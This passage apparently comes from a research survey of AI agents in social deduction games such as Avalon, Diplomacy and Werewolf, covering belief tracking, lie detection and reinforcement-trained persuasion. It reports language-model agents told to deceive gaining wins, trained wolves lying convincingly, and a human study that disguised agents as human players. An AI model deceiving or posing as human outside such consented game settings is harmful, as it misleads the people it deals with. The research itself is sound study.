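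In further games without people, O'Neill and colleagues changed the agents' instructions. Agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3 per cent of games, and unmodified agents won 22.2 per cent. Telling agents to press for better terms raised the win rate to 30.9 per cent, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 per cent. Deception therefore helped, at least against language models that accept nearly every deal, although CICERO's developers had argued that lying is bad strategy in Diplomacy. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game in which 15 models played 54 matches, models made many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted the ones they received. Two players have little to gain from an alliance, so that result reflects the game more than the models. No one has tested whether a model instructed to deceive would also do better against people, who refuse more deals.

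## Avalon: working out who is lying from votes, missions and talk

Diplomacy players hide their plans, but everyone can see which country each of them controls. In Avalon the sides are secret, so a Good player has to work out who the opponents are before it makes sense to cooperate with anyone. In the earlier five-player example, Eve could only partly work this out from the quest results. She also had to know how Good and Evil players tend to behave, which isn't in the rules. Avalon programs differ mainly in where they get that knowledge. They can get it from games against themselves, a language model's general training, records of human games, or memories of particular players.

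### DeepRole: search without talk

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepRole, which plays five-player Avalon with the Merlin and Assassin roles. It works only from proposals, votes and quest results, without conversation.

There are 60 ways to deal the roles among five players. DeepRole keeps a probability for each complete assignment of roles and updates them all as the game goes on:

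P(assignment, given the events) is proportional to P(assignment) × L × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

Here π₁ is the probability that the first player would have acted as they did if they held the role in that assignment, and so on for the others. L is 0 if the quest results rule the assignment out, and 1 otherwise. DeepRole needs L because it calculates the π terms one player at a time. For example, if Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, they can't both be Good, because Good players always pass quests. Their separate π terms don't capture this, so L is needed to rule out assignments in which both are Good.

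The π terms serve the same purpose as the accusation rates of 0.9 and 0.6 in Eve's calculation. DeepRole takes them from its own strategy, which it computes by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method also used in strong poker programs. The program runs through possible continuations of the game many times, and after each pass it calculates how much better each action would have done and makes the better actions more likely. Avalon has at least 10^56 situations that a player could face, too many to search to the end of the game, so DeepRole looks ahead only as far as the next proposal. One of 45 neural networks, trained through self-play, then estimates Good's chance of winning under each assignment of roles.

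DeepRole therefore expects other players to behave as it would in their place. DORA, the self-trained Diplomacy agent, played badly against people because it made the same assumption, and finished 32nd among them. There is also no proof that counterfactual regret minimisation reaches an equilibrium with more than two players. Yet Serrino and colleagues report that DeepRole beat the other programs they tested it against, in more than 20,000 simulated games for each mix of players. They also report that it outperformed human players on a popular Avalon website, both as a teammate and as an opponent.

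Self-play probably worked better here because Avalon without talk leaves little room for conventions. Players can only propose teams, vote on them, and pass or fail missions, and much of the evidence comes from rules that apply to every opponent. The result therefore doesn't show whether a program could learn to interpret what people say without learning from people.

### The first language-model players

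In 2023 researchers began having language models play the whole game, including the talk. In AvalonBench, a model received the rules, its role, its own summary of the game so far and the latest discussion. It then wrote its decision in ordinary sentences, and another model converted it into a legal move.

When Light and colleagues had ChatGPT play as Good against scripted Evil players, it won 22.2 per cent of games. A scripted Good player won 38.2 per cent, even though it ignored all talk and votes and only ruled out impossible assignments of roles. As Evil, ChatGPT won 66.7 per cent, slightly above the scripted player's 61.8 per cent, perhaps because an Evil player already knows everyone's side and has less to infer. ChatGPT could not win by persuasion in these games, because the scripted players ignored what anyone said.

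*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes typical mistakes by models playing the game. In one game, the Assassin proposed replacing a Good member of a party with an Evil one, claiming this would add balance and help expose the Evil players. A model playing a Servant accepted the argument and concluded that Evil players could help a quest succeed. In another game, a model playing Merlin objected to a party by announcing that it was Merlin and that the party contained an Evil player.

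Their remedy, recursive contemplation or ReCon, changes only the instructions that the model receives. Before speaking, it goes through these steps:

1. It guesses every player's role from the game so far, starting from its previous guess.
2. It thinks privately about the situation and drafts a statement.
3. It works out how each of the other roles, Good and Evil, would take the draft.
4. It revises its thoughts and the draft, and sends only the revised statement.

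The first step is first-order reasoning about other players, and the third is second-order. A Merlin who takes the third step should notice that the draft would reveal his identity to the Assassin.

Wang and colleagues compared ReCon with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using ChatGPT and Claude. ReCon won more often as both Good and Evil, and removing any of its parts made it worse. Guessing what other players thought helped most when the model played Good, while revising the draft helped more when it played Evil. In a separate test, they collected more than 2,300 statements from 20 games, and GPT-4 preferred ReCon's on all six criteria, including concealment and persuasiveness. The persuasiveness result is weak evidence of social influence, since nobody measured whether the statements changed a vote.

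ReCon prompts a language model to reason about roles, but the model still expresses its beliefs as sentences. Nothing ensures that these beliefs imply the right number of Evil players or stay consistent from one quest to the next.

### GRAIL: keeping the beliefs outside the language model

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, an agent in which a probability model, rather than the language model, tracks who is Evil. The language model interprets the talk and writes the messages. GRAIL plays a six-player version of Avalon with four Good and two Evil players and no special roles.

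GRAIL's probability model is a factor graph, which links variables to functions, called factors, that score combinations of the variables' values. The graph has a variable for each player's role and for each quest's party, vote and result. One factor allows only role assignments with exactly two Evil players. Each player also has a factor that gives the probability that they are Evil, given the record of parties, votes and results.

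A small neural network supplies those probabilities. It captures how Good and Evil people tend to behave, which the rules don't determine. The team trained it on 104,423 recorded online games, using only the parties, votes and results, although 2,500 to 5,000 games would have done nearly as well. The network's own accuracy is modest, with an F-score of about 0.61 on games it had not trained on, partly because that figure includes early rounds with very little evidence.

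GRAIL then combines the scores by max-product belief propagation, in which variables and factors repeatedly exchange messages until the values settle. Each player's final value, which the team calls GRAIL's belief about that player, compares the most probable complete assignment in which the player is Evil with the most probable one in which they are Good.

The language model reads the chat along with GRAIL's previous beliefs and answers "higher", "lower" or "same" for each player. It never gives a number, because language models handle numbers badly. The program turns the answer into a prior probability of being Evil:

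- higher: 0.5 + β
- lower: 0.5 − β
- same: 0.5

The team sets β close to 0 early in the game and raises it later. It also uses a smaller β with smaller language models, because they misread the talk more often. When the team counted the answer "higher" as a guess that the player was Evil, the F-score was 0.73 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### One update, step by step

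Suppose GRAIL plays Eve, who is Good, and a sixth player, Frank, has joined the other four. Two quests are over. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows GRAIL's method.

| Player | Network's estimate | Belief before the talk | Language model's answer | Belief after the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.60 | 0.69 | same | 0.69 |
| Bob | 0.50 | 0.60 | lower | 0.40 |
| Carol | 0.40 | 0.40 | higher | 0.60 |
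| Dave | 0.30 | 0.30 | same | 0.30 |
| Frank | 0.20 | 0.20 | same | 0.20 |

The estimates correspond to odds of 1.5, 1, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.25. Exactly two of the five players are Evil, and the weight of a pair is the product of its members' odds. The heaviest pair with Alice is Alice and Bob, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The heaviest pair without her is Bob and Carol, at 1 × 0.67 = 0.67. The belief that Alice is Evil is therefore 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67) = 0.69. This is higher than the network's estimate because two players must be Evil and she has the highest odds.

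Then Carol contradicts something she said earlier, while Bob makes an argument that fits the record. The language model outputs "higher" for Carol and "lower" for Bob. If β is 0.1, their priors become 0.6 and 0.4, which multiplies Carol's odds by 1.5 and Bob's by 0.67, so Carol overtakes Bob as the more suspected player.

GRAIL always approves the first party of the game. After that, it approves a party only if it gives every member less than a 0.5 chance of being Evil. Before the discussion, Eve would have voted against sending herself, Bob, Dave and Frank on the third quest, and now she votes for it. Talk can decide a close case, but it can't make up for a very bad record. If the network gave a player a 0.9 chance of being Evil, an answer of "lower" would reduce this to 0.86, before the graph takes account of the other players. A language model on its own has no such limit and may be too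 easily persuaded, as when the larger Llama model tended to let Evil players join a party if they asked.

The graph is simpler than DeepRole's list of 60 assignments. Its only link between players' roles is the rule that two of them are Evil, so it can't represent that exactly one of Alice and Bob is Evil. The network may partly make up for this because it uses the whole record of quests to score each player.

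### GRAIL against other agents

In Rahimirad and colleagues' experiments, teams of four identical Good agents played 20 games against each of several pairs of Evil agents. GRAIL and ReCon ran on GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models from 2025, made their own decisions. The table gives the Good team's win rate.

| Good team | Against random players | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Average |
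|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

(For o4-mini the paper prints an average of 40 per cent, which its four figures don't support.)

GRAIL won 60 of 80 games to DeepSeek-R1's 57, so the two were about equally good. The comparison with ReCon is a little unfair to ReCon, which Wang and colleagues designed partly to keep secrets such as Merlin's. These games had no Merlin, so Good players had nothing to hide.

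However, GRAIL wrote only about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per game, compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. It also performed well with small language models. When beliefs came only from the graph and the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the messages, the team still won 75 per cent of its games. Without the graph, when beliefs came only from the language model's answers, results fell sharply as the model got smaller. Reasoning agents also did badly with the 70- and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1.

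Adding the talk to the graph made beliefs accurate sooner, by the third quest instead of the fourth or fifth. How much the agent helped its team depended on its teammates. One GRAIL agent among three ReCon agents won 20 per cent of games against ReCon and 25 per cent against o4-mini, hardly better than four ReCon agents. Four GRAIL agents won 45 per cent against ReCon and 90 per cent against o4-mini. A player who reads others well gains little if the rest of the table votes the wrong way, and GRAIL is weak at changing their votes. Its developers say it often fails to present its reasoning persuasively.

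### Fifteen games against people

The study with people involved 44 college students, who volunteered and received a $10 gift card. In each game, two people played Evil, and one person played Good alongside three agents. Each group played twice, once with GRAIL and once with o4-mini, and the researchers varied the order. (One group was missing a participant, so a fourth agent took the empty Good seat in both of its games.)

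The participants weren't told that any player was a program. The researchers ran two groups at the same time in one computer lab, so each of the six people there seemed to be playing with the other five. They also split the agents' messages into sentences and delayed each by five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Some participants noticed non-human players anyway.

The Good team won ten of its 15 games with GRAIL (67 per cent) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27 per cent), a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The votes give stronger evidence. If a vote for or against a party counts as a guess about whether it contains an Evil player, GRAIL's votes were significantly better guesses than those of both the human Good players and o4-mini.

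Afterwards the participants rated each Good player on a scale from 1 to 5. The Evil players rated GRAIL's comments 3.88 for helpfulness, compared with 3.57 for the human Good player's and 2.95 for o4-mini's. Their ratings for contributing to the team's success didn't clearly differ between GRAIL and the human player. These raters knew from the start who was Good, and more of them had just lost to GRAIL, so its ratings may partly reflect the result. The human Good players had no human teammate to rate, so they could only compare the agents, and they rated GRAIL slightly higher than o4-mini.

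Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The opponents were novices, and one of the four Good players was a person in nearly every game. No games had four human Good players, so it is unknown whether people would have won more or less than 67 per cent of games from the same seats. The study left out DeepSeek-R1, the only agent that had come close to GRAIL, because its online service was slow and unreliable.

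GRAIL's estimates of who was Evil became nearly certain by the end of long games against other agents, but stayed less certain against people. The language model's adjustments also made more difference with people, which suggests that human speech reveals more than agents' speech, or at least different things.

GRAIL has played only on the Good side, in a version of Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin. It has never had to hide information or make others believe something false, and its graph doesn't represent second-order beliefs, which would help it do so.

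### Remembering who lied last time

GRAIL's network captures how people in general behave, but friends who play Avalon every week also know how each other behave when Evil. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave GPT-5.1 agents a chance to learn this over 188 games, most of them with memory. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes on their own play and on every other player, which they could read in later games.

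In one series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row and used their notes. Ellawela found 105 remarks in the discussions that referred to earlier games, such as a preference for starting with a pair who had played cautiously before. He also counted words of praise in the notes from the first 20 games. In the games that followed, the two most praised players joined 150 approved parties, 46 per cent more than the 103 joined by the two least praised.

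This shows that reputations formed, but not that they were accurate. All five agents were copies of the same model, so any difference in character had to come from chance, the roles they drew, or the notes. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games he played as Good and never after games he played as Evil. But they wrote the notes after seeing the roles, so this may be hindsight. A better test would be whether the notes helped agents identify Evil players in the next game, but Ellawela doesn't report that test.

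In his matched sets of 60 games each, with five to ten players, Evil won 40 games when the agents had memory and 48 when they did not. Memory may have helped Good, though a gap of that size could be chance. By game 35, some agents were warning the others that a pair trusted in earlier games might have drawn Evil roles this time.

Ellawela also varied how long the model reasoned before it acted. Evil players sometimes pass early quests to gain trust and sabotage later ones. They did so in nine of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, and in none of six with low effort, though across all the low-effort games with five players they did so in 27 of 76. The samples are small, but this strategy makes a successful quest much weaker evidence that its members are Good. The scripted player in AvalonBench allows for this by never treating a successful quest as proof that its members are Good.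 GRAIL's network can account for the strategy only to the extent that people used it in its training games.

### Training a detector on labelled lies

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model to interpret what players say. Their corpus has 5,000 statements from 250 games, each with three Good and two Evil players. One Good player is an investigator who has to name both Evil players.

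The corpus sorts statements into 37 tactics on a grid. One axis is how speakers treat the truth, whether they share it openly, frame it selectively, ignore it or contradict it. The other is their goal, which may be to cooperate, protect themselves, exploit a situation or sabotage others. Cherry-picking, for example, is selective framing for advantage. A "truthful misdirection" uses accurate statements to do harm, so a detector that looked only for false statements would miss it.

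The corpus also contains the investigator's reasoning for every round. The investigator explains each player's behaviour first as if the player were Good and then as if they were Evil, assigns a level of suspicion, and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, the reasoning also covers what the player wants the investigator to believe.

Language models wrote nearly all of this material. Saad and colleagues fixed the roles, parties and quest results, then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write dialogue to match assigned tactics. In 93 per cent of the resulting games, the investigators correctly name both Evil players in their reasoning. A random choice among the pairs that the quest results allow would be right in about 32 per cent. They conclude that the dialogue supplies most of the evidence, which is true of these games. But the models' instructions depended on each player's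 side, so the dialogue may reveal far more than human talk does.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 225 of the games. The model first learned to imitate the investigators' reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it for suspecting and naming the right players. The best version named exactly the two Evil players in 18 of the other 25 games. The untrained model did so in 6 or 12, depending on the prompt.

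Results were less convincing on 20 recorded games between people, of which the same detector solved seven. The untrained model solved eight with one prompt and four with another, and random guessing would solve about two. Training did help the model name suspects round by round, raising its F-score from below 0.5 to 0.58. So the detector learned something that carries over to human speech, but its final verdicts were no more reliable than before. Zhang and colleagues had also found that small models infer hidden roles much better after training directly on that task, though there too the talk came from other models.

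### Are language models now good enough at tracking beliefs?

The GRAIL experiments support the claim that, in 2025, language models small and fast enough to chat with people in real time were poor at tracking beliefs, and that a simple graph made up for most of the deficit. They don't support the broader claim that language models can't keep track of who believes or hides what, because DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and reasons at length before each move, nearly matched GRAIL without a graph.

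Models have improved a great deal since then. Saad and colleagues gave four general-purpose models from 2026 the same 25 games they had given their detector.

| Model | Games solved, of 25 | Solved of the 10 that ended after three quests | Solved of the 10 that ended after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7 | 5 |
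| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Without special training, the two strongest models solved nine of the ten short games. They did worse in long games, even though the extra evidence should make those easier. Rahimirad and colleagues had seen a similar decline in the fifth round for o4-mini and ReCon, so models may still lose track of a long history.

The design of the test is another possible explanation. Each prompt contained the record of only the last three rounds, along with the model's own notes from the previous two. This covered all of a three-quest game, but by the fifth quest the model could no longer see the first two results, either of which could be decisive. Unlike the trained detector, the general models had not been trained on prompts of this kind, and they might do better with the full record, which would easily fit into their prompts.

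Nobody appears to have rerun GRAIL's comparison using models from 2026, against either other agents or people. A rerun would probably find that the graph gives little or no advantage in accuracy in games between agents, since its lead over the best 2025 model was only three games in 80. The outcome against people is harder to predict, because GRAIL's network learned from tens of thousands of human games, while a general model has to rely on its ordinary training for how people vote and sabotage.

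A separate belief tracker is also useful, whether or not it helps the agent win, because researchers can inspect it. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes one for Werewolf that keeps a probability for every role each player might hold and updates it after claims, votes and deaths. Unlike GRAIL, where the beliefs decide the votes, this system gives the language model at most a summary, such as a list of top suspects, and lets it make its own decision. After the game, researchers can replay each change of belief, see what caused it, and check whether the model acted on it.

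## Werewolf: agents trained by reinforcement and tested against people

A Werewolf player who has identified the wolves still has to decide what to say, whom to vote for and, in some roles, whom to kill or protect at night. Opponents who can predict those decisions can exploit them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf* that language models can be very predictable even when they reason correctly.

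In their simplest test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. In each game, they asked it to work out the equilibrium strategy and then make a move. It correctly answered every time that a player should choose each option with probability one third. But its moves were clearly biased towards rock, so an opponent who always played paper would have won more games than they lost. They attribute the bias to the text GPT-4 was trained on.

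The same thing happened in their version of Werewolf, which has two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. On the first night the wolves know nothing about the other five players, so they should kill one at random. An agent that only followed its prompt tended to kill Player 0, so a doctor who always protected Player 0 would often have saved the victim.

The prompted agent also made plain mistakes. As the doctor, it should have protected itself on the first night, but it protected someone else 38 per cent of the time. If the wolves choose at random, they target the doctor with probability 1/5, or 0.20. From the doctor's viewpoint, they target any other given player with probability 4/6 × 1/5, or 0.13, because that player might be a wolf. When two players both claimed to be the seer, the agent declined to vote 69 per cent of the time, although one of the two was almost certainly a wolf.

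### One model proposes and another chooses

Xu and colleagues kept the language model for reading and writing but took the final choice away from it. Their agent makes each decision in three steps:

1. The language model guesses every other player's role and how confident it is in the guess. The program turns this into a reliability score. If the model is 9 out of 10 sure that Alice is a wolf, her reliability is 11 − 9 = 2, and her statements go on a list of possible lies. If it is 9 out of 10 sure that she is not a wolf, her reliability is 9 and her statements count as possible truths.
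2. The language model proposes three different actions. For speeches it writes one at a time, and each prompt asks for something strategically different from those already written.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, assigns a probability to each proposal and draws one.

In one example, a wolf's three proposals are to pose as the seer and accuse the player who is probably the real seer, to cast doubt on two other players, and to say very little.

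CICERO's planner also chose what its language model would write about, but from the legal orders in Diplomacy. Werewolf has no such list for speech. Xu and colleagues built a comparison agent with 13 fixed options, such as "claim to be the Seer" or "target player 3", and it won less often. A wolf whose partner is under suspicion can defend the partner, change the subject or join the accusation, but none of the 13 options reliably produces these responses.

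The language model, GPT-3.5, was kept fixed while the small network learned, mainly from a reward of 100 points for winning and a penalty of 100 for losing. In each training game the network controlled four players. The other three were earlier versions of the network or prompted agents with set styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. Unlike CICERO and GRAIL, the agent was trained without records of human games. This could have caused the problem that DORA had with human conventions, but a model trained on human writing proposed everything the agent said, so it could not drift into a private language.

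To see which parts mattered, the team removed them one after another and had each reduced agent play against the full one.

| Agent | Win rate on the villagers' side | Win rate as the wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Language model chooses among its own proposals | 23% | 61% |
| Language model makes only one proposal | 22% | 61% |
| No deduction of roles either | 16% | 54% |

Having three proposals instead of one made no difference when the language model chose among them, because it chose with the same bias. Reinforcement learning added seven to nine points. In a further comparison, using the trained network for votes and night actions seemed to help the villagers more, while using it for speeches seemed to help the wolves more. These differences are within the margins of error, though they would make sense, since only wolves need to invent a story.

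The trained wolves lied in ways that experienced players would recognise. One wolf, speaking last before the vote, noticed that nobody had claimed to be the seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player when no one could reply. Another wolf, whose partner had been exposed by the real seer, voted against that partner to look trustworthy. The wolves also made mistakes. Some revealed their private reasoning during the discussion, and one that had claimed to be the doctor might say the next day that it had learned nothing overnight.

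### The test with 160 people

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 adults fluent in English. Twenty of them each played ten games against six copies of the trained agent. The other 140 formed 20 groups of seven. Each group played ten games among themselves, ten with one person replaced by the trained agent, and ten with one person replaced by an untrained agent that made deductions but only one proposal. Every figure in the table is a win rate over 100 games.

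| Player in the seventh seat | With six trained agents, villagers' side | With six trained agents, as a wolf | With six people, villagers' side | With six people, as a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The claim that the agent is comparable to an average human player rests on the last two columns. Among six people, the trained agent won 36 per cent of games on the villagers' side and a person won 38 per cent. As a wolf, the agent won 67 per cent and a person won 66 per cent.

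These averages are close, but Xu and colleagues do not estimate how large a difference they could have missed. With 100 games per figure, the 95 per cent interval for the gap on the villagers' side runs from about 15 points in the person's favour to 11 points in the agent's. For wolves, it runs from about 12 points in the person's favour to 14 in the agent's. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because all the games came from the same 20 groups. Xu and colleagues also state that the agent beat people when copies of the agent filled the other six seats, but its leads were only two and three points.

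The test is also poor at distinguishing good players from mediocre ones. A villager wins or loses with four teammates, so one player has a limited effect on the result. The untrained agent was clearly weaker in games between agents, but when it played as a villager among people, it won only nine percentage points less often than a person did. The trained agent's overall lead over the untrained one, 52 per cent to 42, is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

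Participants knew which player was the program, unlike the people in CICERO's league. They may have distrusted it for that reason, or learned its habits over ten games in a row. Either would make the agent's results more impressive. But the study didn't require experience with Werewolf, so it doesn't show how the agent would do against regular players.

### Deep Wolf, an earlier attempt

Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, had tested an agent called Deep Wolf against people, with much weaker results. Their game has five players: a werewolf, a seer, two villagers and a betrayer. The betrayer is a human character who wins if the werewolf wins, and the seer's check identifies the betrayer as a villager.

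Deep Wolf relied on a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from the conversation so far and a possible next action. The team recorded 48 games played in Japanese among 15 people, translated them into English and trained the network on 32 of them. They rewrote each training game from the viewpoint of each of the five players, with the other four players' numbers in all 24 possible orders. This produced 32 × 5 × 24 = 3,840 training examples, though from only 32 different games.

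During play, Deep Wolf took about 100 sentences that people had used in the same role, estimated its chance of winning after saying each one, and chose the one with the highest estimate. The network sometimes lost track of which player it was, so the team trained 20 separate networks, one for each combination of role and player number.

Deep Wolf won 29 per cent of its games as the werewolf, compared with an average of 52 per cent for human players, and 25 per cent as the seer, compared with 60. It won about as often as people did when playing the betrayer (44 per cent to 45) or a villager (56 to 55). Shibata and colleagues call the differences as werewolf and seer significant, but they don't state how many games Deep Wolf played. Rates of 29 and 44 per cent would fit two wins in seven games and four in nine, and samples that small could not establish even a large gap.

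Still, the pattern across roles is plausible. A villager can get by with vague remarks, but a seer has to report a particular finding and a werewolf has to answer particular accusations, and these are hard to do with a fixed set of other people's sentences. Even Deep Wolf's wins are weak evidence of skill at deception. In the one game that Shibata and colleagues print in full, the seer correctly identified Deep Wolf as the werewolf on the second day. Deep Wolf won because the betrayer then announced his role and offered to vote with it, giving them a majority against the seer.

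### Training the language model on reading and influence

Two later projects applied learning more directly to language. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Xu's group that optimises an abstract space of strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation, the method DeepRole used in Avalon. DeepRole could compare a short list of legal actions, but free speech has no such list, so this kind of method needs a way to group sentences into a manageable number of strategies.

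In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on training the language model itself. Their experiments with rewards for winning alone had produced erratic progress, so they built a reward out of smaller parts:

R = a × reading + b × influence + c × useful events − d × format errors − e × leaks

The weights a to e set how much each part of the formula counts. Useful events include voting out a wolf or protecting a teammate, and leaks are public statements that give away secret information. The formula does not include winning, and the team recorded wins separately to check whether the rewarded skills helped agents win.

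The reading score in Werewolf is the F-score of the model's list of suspected wolves. If there are three wolves, a villager who names two of them and one innocent player scores 0.67, and one who names one wolf and nobody else scores 0.5. A villager's influence score measures how much other players follow the villager's lead in voting out a wolf.

During training, the model plays several games under comparable conditions. Each game's score is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the best game scores +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the others 0. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the best game and less likely to repeat what it did in the worst.

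Training on reading alone changed how a model used evidence. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.42 on the first day of Werewolf games, 0.38 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so it got worse as it learned more about the other players. After training, it scored 0.53, 0.68 and 0.75. Fewer games last until the third day, so the later scores come from a different set of games, but this applies equally before and after training. When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, the gain appeared in all four runs and ranged from 15 to 36 points.

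In the team's prompting test, Qwen3-4B's win rate nearly halved when it planned how to sway others without writing down its beliefs. The win rates of the four other untrained models changed less. The table gives every model's win rate on the villagers' side.

| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
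| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Combining stated beliefs with influence was best for every model. The gains of three and five points for GLM-4-9B and DeepSeek-7B could easily be chance, but it would be surprising for chance to favour the same condition in all five models. Influence without stated beliefs hurt only one model, so the table does not support the stronger idea that it is usually harmful.

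Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to play every villager, using both rewards. Its win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in six-player games, and from about 10 per cent to at least 95 in nine-player games. To check whether the model had merely found a weakness in one opponent, the team tested the nine-player version against nine other models playing the wolves, with 100 games each. It won 72 per cent of games against Kimi-K2.5, its hardest opponent, and 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B. Its reading scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, and other players followed its intended vote between 58 and 73 per cent of the time.

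The win rates are good evidence that the villagers had learned more than the habits of a single opponent. However, seven of the nine opponents were Qwen models, a family the team also used heavily in training. The team did not run the untrained villagers against the same nine opponents, so the gain from training is unknown, although it is probably large because untrained models rarely won as villagers in the other experiments.

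The influence figures are harder to interpret. The trained model played all the villagers, so the players who followed its lead were mostly copies of itself. Copies may agree because they reason alike or because they have learned a shared way of signalling, and neither would help a single trained villager among unfamiliar players. DORA had the same problem when it played Diplomacy with people. Putting one trained villager among untrained ones would test whether its influence carries over, but Zhang and colleagues did something similar only in their smaller experiments on single votes and messages.

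People did not play against the trained model either. In what Zhang and colleagues call a human evaluation, raters scored complete game records. They didn't know which version of the model had played, but they could see all the roles and the villagers' private reasoning. Each version received 89 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
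| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Correct strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained version got the higher overall rating 42 times and the lower one seven times. It still scored below the middle of the scale on every measure, and the gain in human-like play could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues note that the trained version kept making repetitive accusations and changing its suspicions abruptly.

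It is also unclear how many of the raters were human. The paper attributes the ratings to invited participants, but one of its checks excludes games where the model Qwen3.7-Plus played the wolves, because that model overlapped with the "scalable evaluator". This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings, perhaps most of them. The paper also seems unfinished, since it calls one of its Avalon training curves a placeholder.

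### The Jester, who wants the village's votes

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager who always votes against the most suspicious player is doing roughly the right thing. This takes only a sense of which behaviour tends to go with being a wolf, not an idea of what anyone else wants. Mittal added a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only if the others vote them out, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester therefore tries to look like a wolf, so the villager's voting rule fails.

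Mittal's game has ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester. There is no seer, because a seer would give the villagers reliable information that did not depend on anyone's behaviour.

To illustrate the change with invented numbers, suppose that a wolf behaves suspiciously with probability 0.6, the Jester with probability 0.9, and everyone else with probability 0.2. A villager faces nine other players: two wolves, the Jester and six harmless players. If one of the nine behaves suspiciously, the relative weights are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for a wolf, 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the Jester and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 for a harmless player. The probability that the suspicious player is a wolf rises from 0.22 to 0.36. But the probability that it is the Jester also rises, from 0.11 to 0.27, and voting out the Jester loses the game at once.

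A wolf knows more, because it knows the suspicious player is not the other wolf. The remaining possibilities are the Jester, with a weight of 0.9, and seven harmless players, with a combined weight of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The chance that the suspicious player is the Jester is therefore 0.39, compared with under 0.02 for someone who has behaved normally. A wolf who wants to win should therefore steer the vote towards a quiet villager. To see this, the wolf has to understand that a third player wants to attract suspicion and that the villagers will misread it. The Jester must look guilty to the villagers without making the wolves realise who it is.

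Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and in each game one model played all ten seats. The Jester won 55 per cent of the games, the villagers 37 per cent and the wolves 8 per cent (five games). In 13 of the 20 games with GPT-4.1, the wolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day and so lost immediately. The prompts had warned every player except the Jester that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

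GPT-4.1's wolves killed the Jester at night in another six games. Mittal counts this as self-sabotage too, but it is less obviously a mistake. It wastes a kill, because the Jester isn't one of the opponents whose numbers the wolves must reduce, but it also removes one way they can lose.

Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager to check whether GPT-4.1 was simply bad at Werewolf. The villagers won all 11 games without a Jester, compared with 35 per cent of matching games with one. Mittal takes the difference as a measure of how badly the model reasons about competing motives.

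The drop doesn't measure that cleanly, because the Jester also makes the game harder for a perfect reasoner. In another of Mittal's tests, a language model read the records of finished games and tried to name each player's role. It identified the Jester 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among four roles. If the conversations contain no sign of who the Jester is, villagers can't find the Jester by thinking harder about motives. The wolves' votes are stronger evidence of a failure, because the wolves knew that a suspicious player outside their pair couldn't be a wolf and had good reason not to vote for that player.

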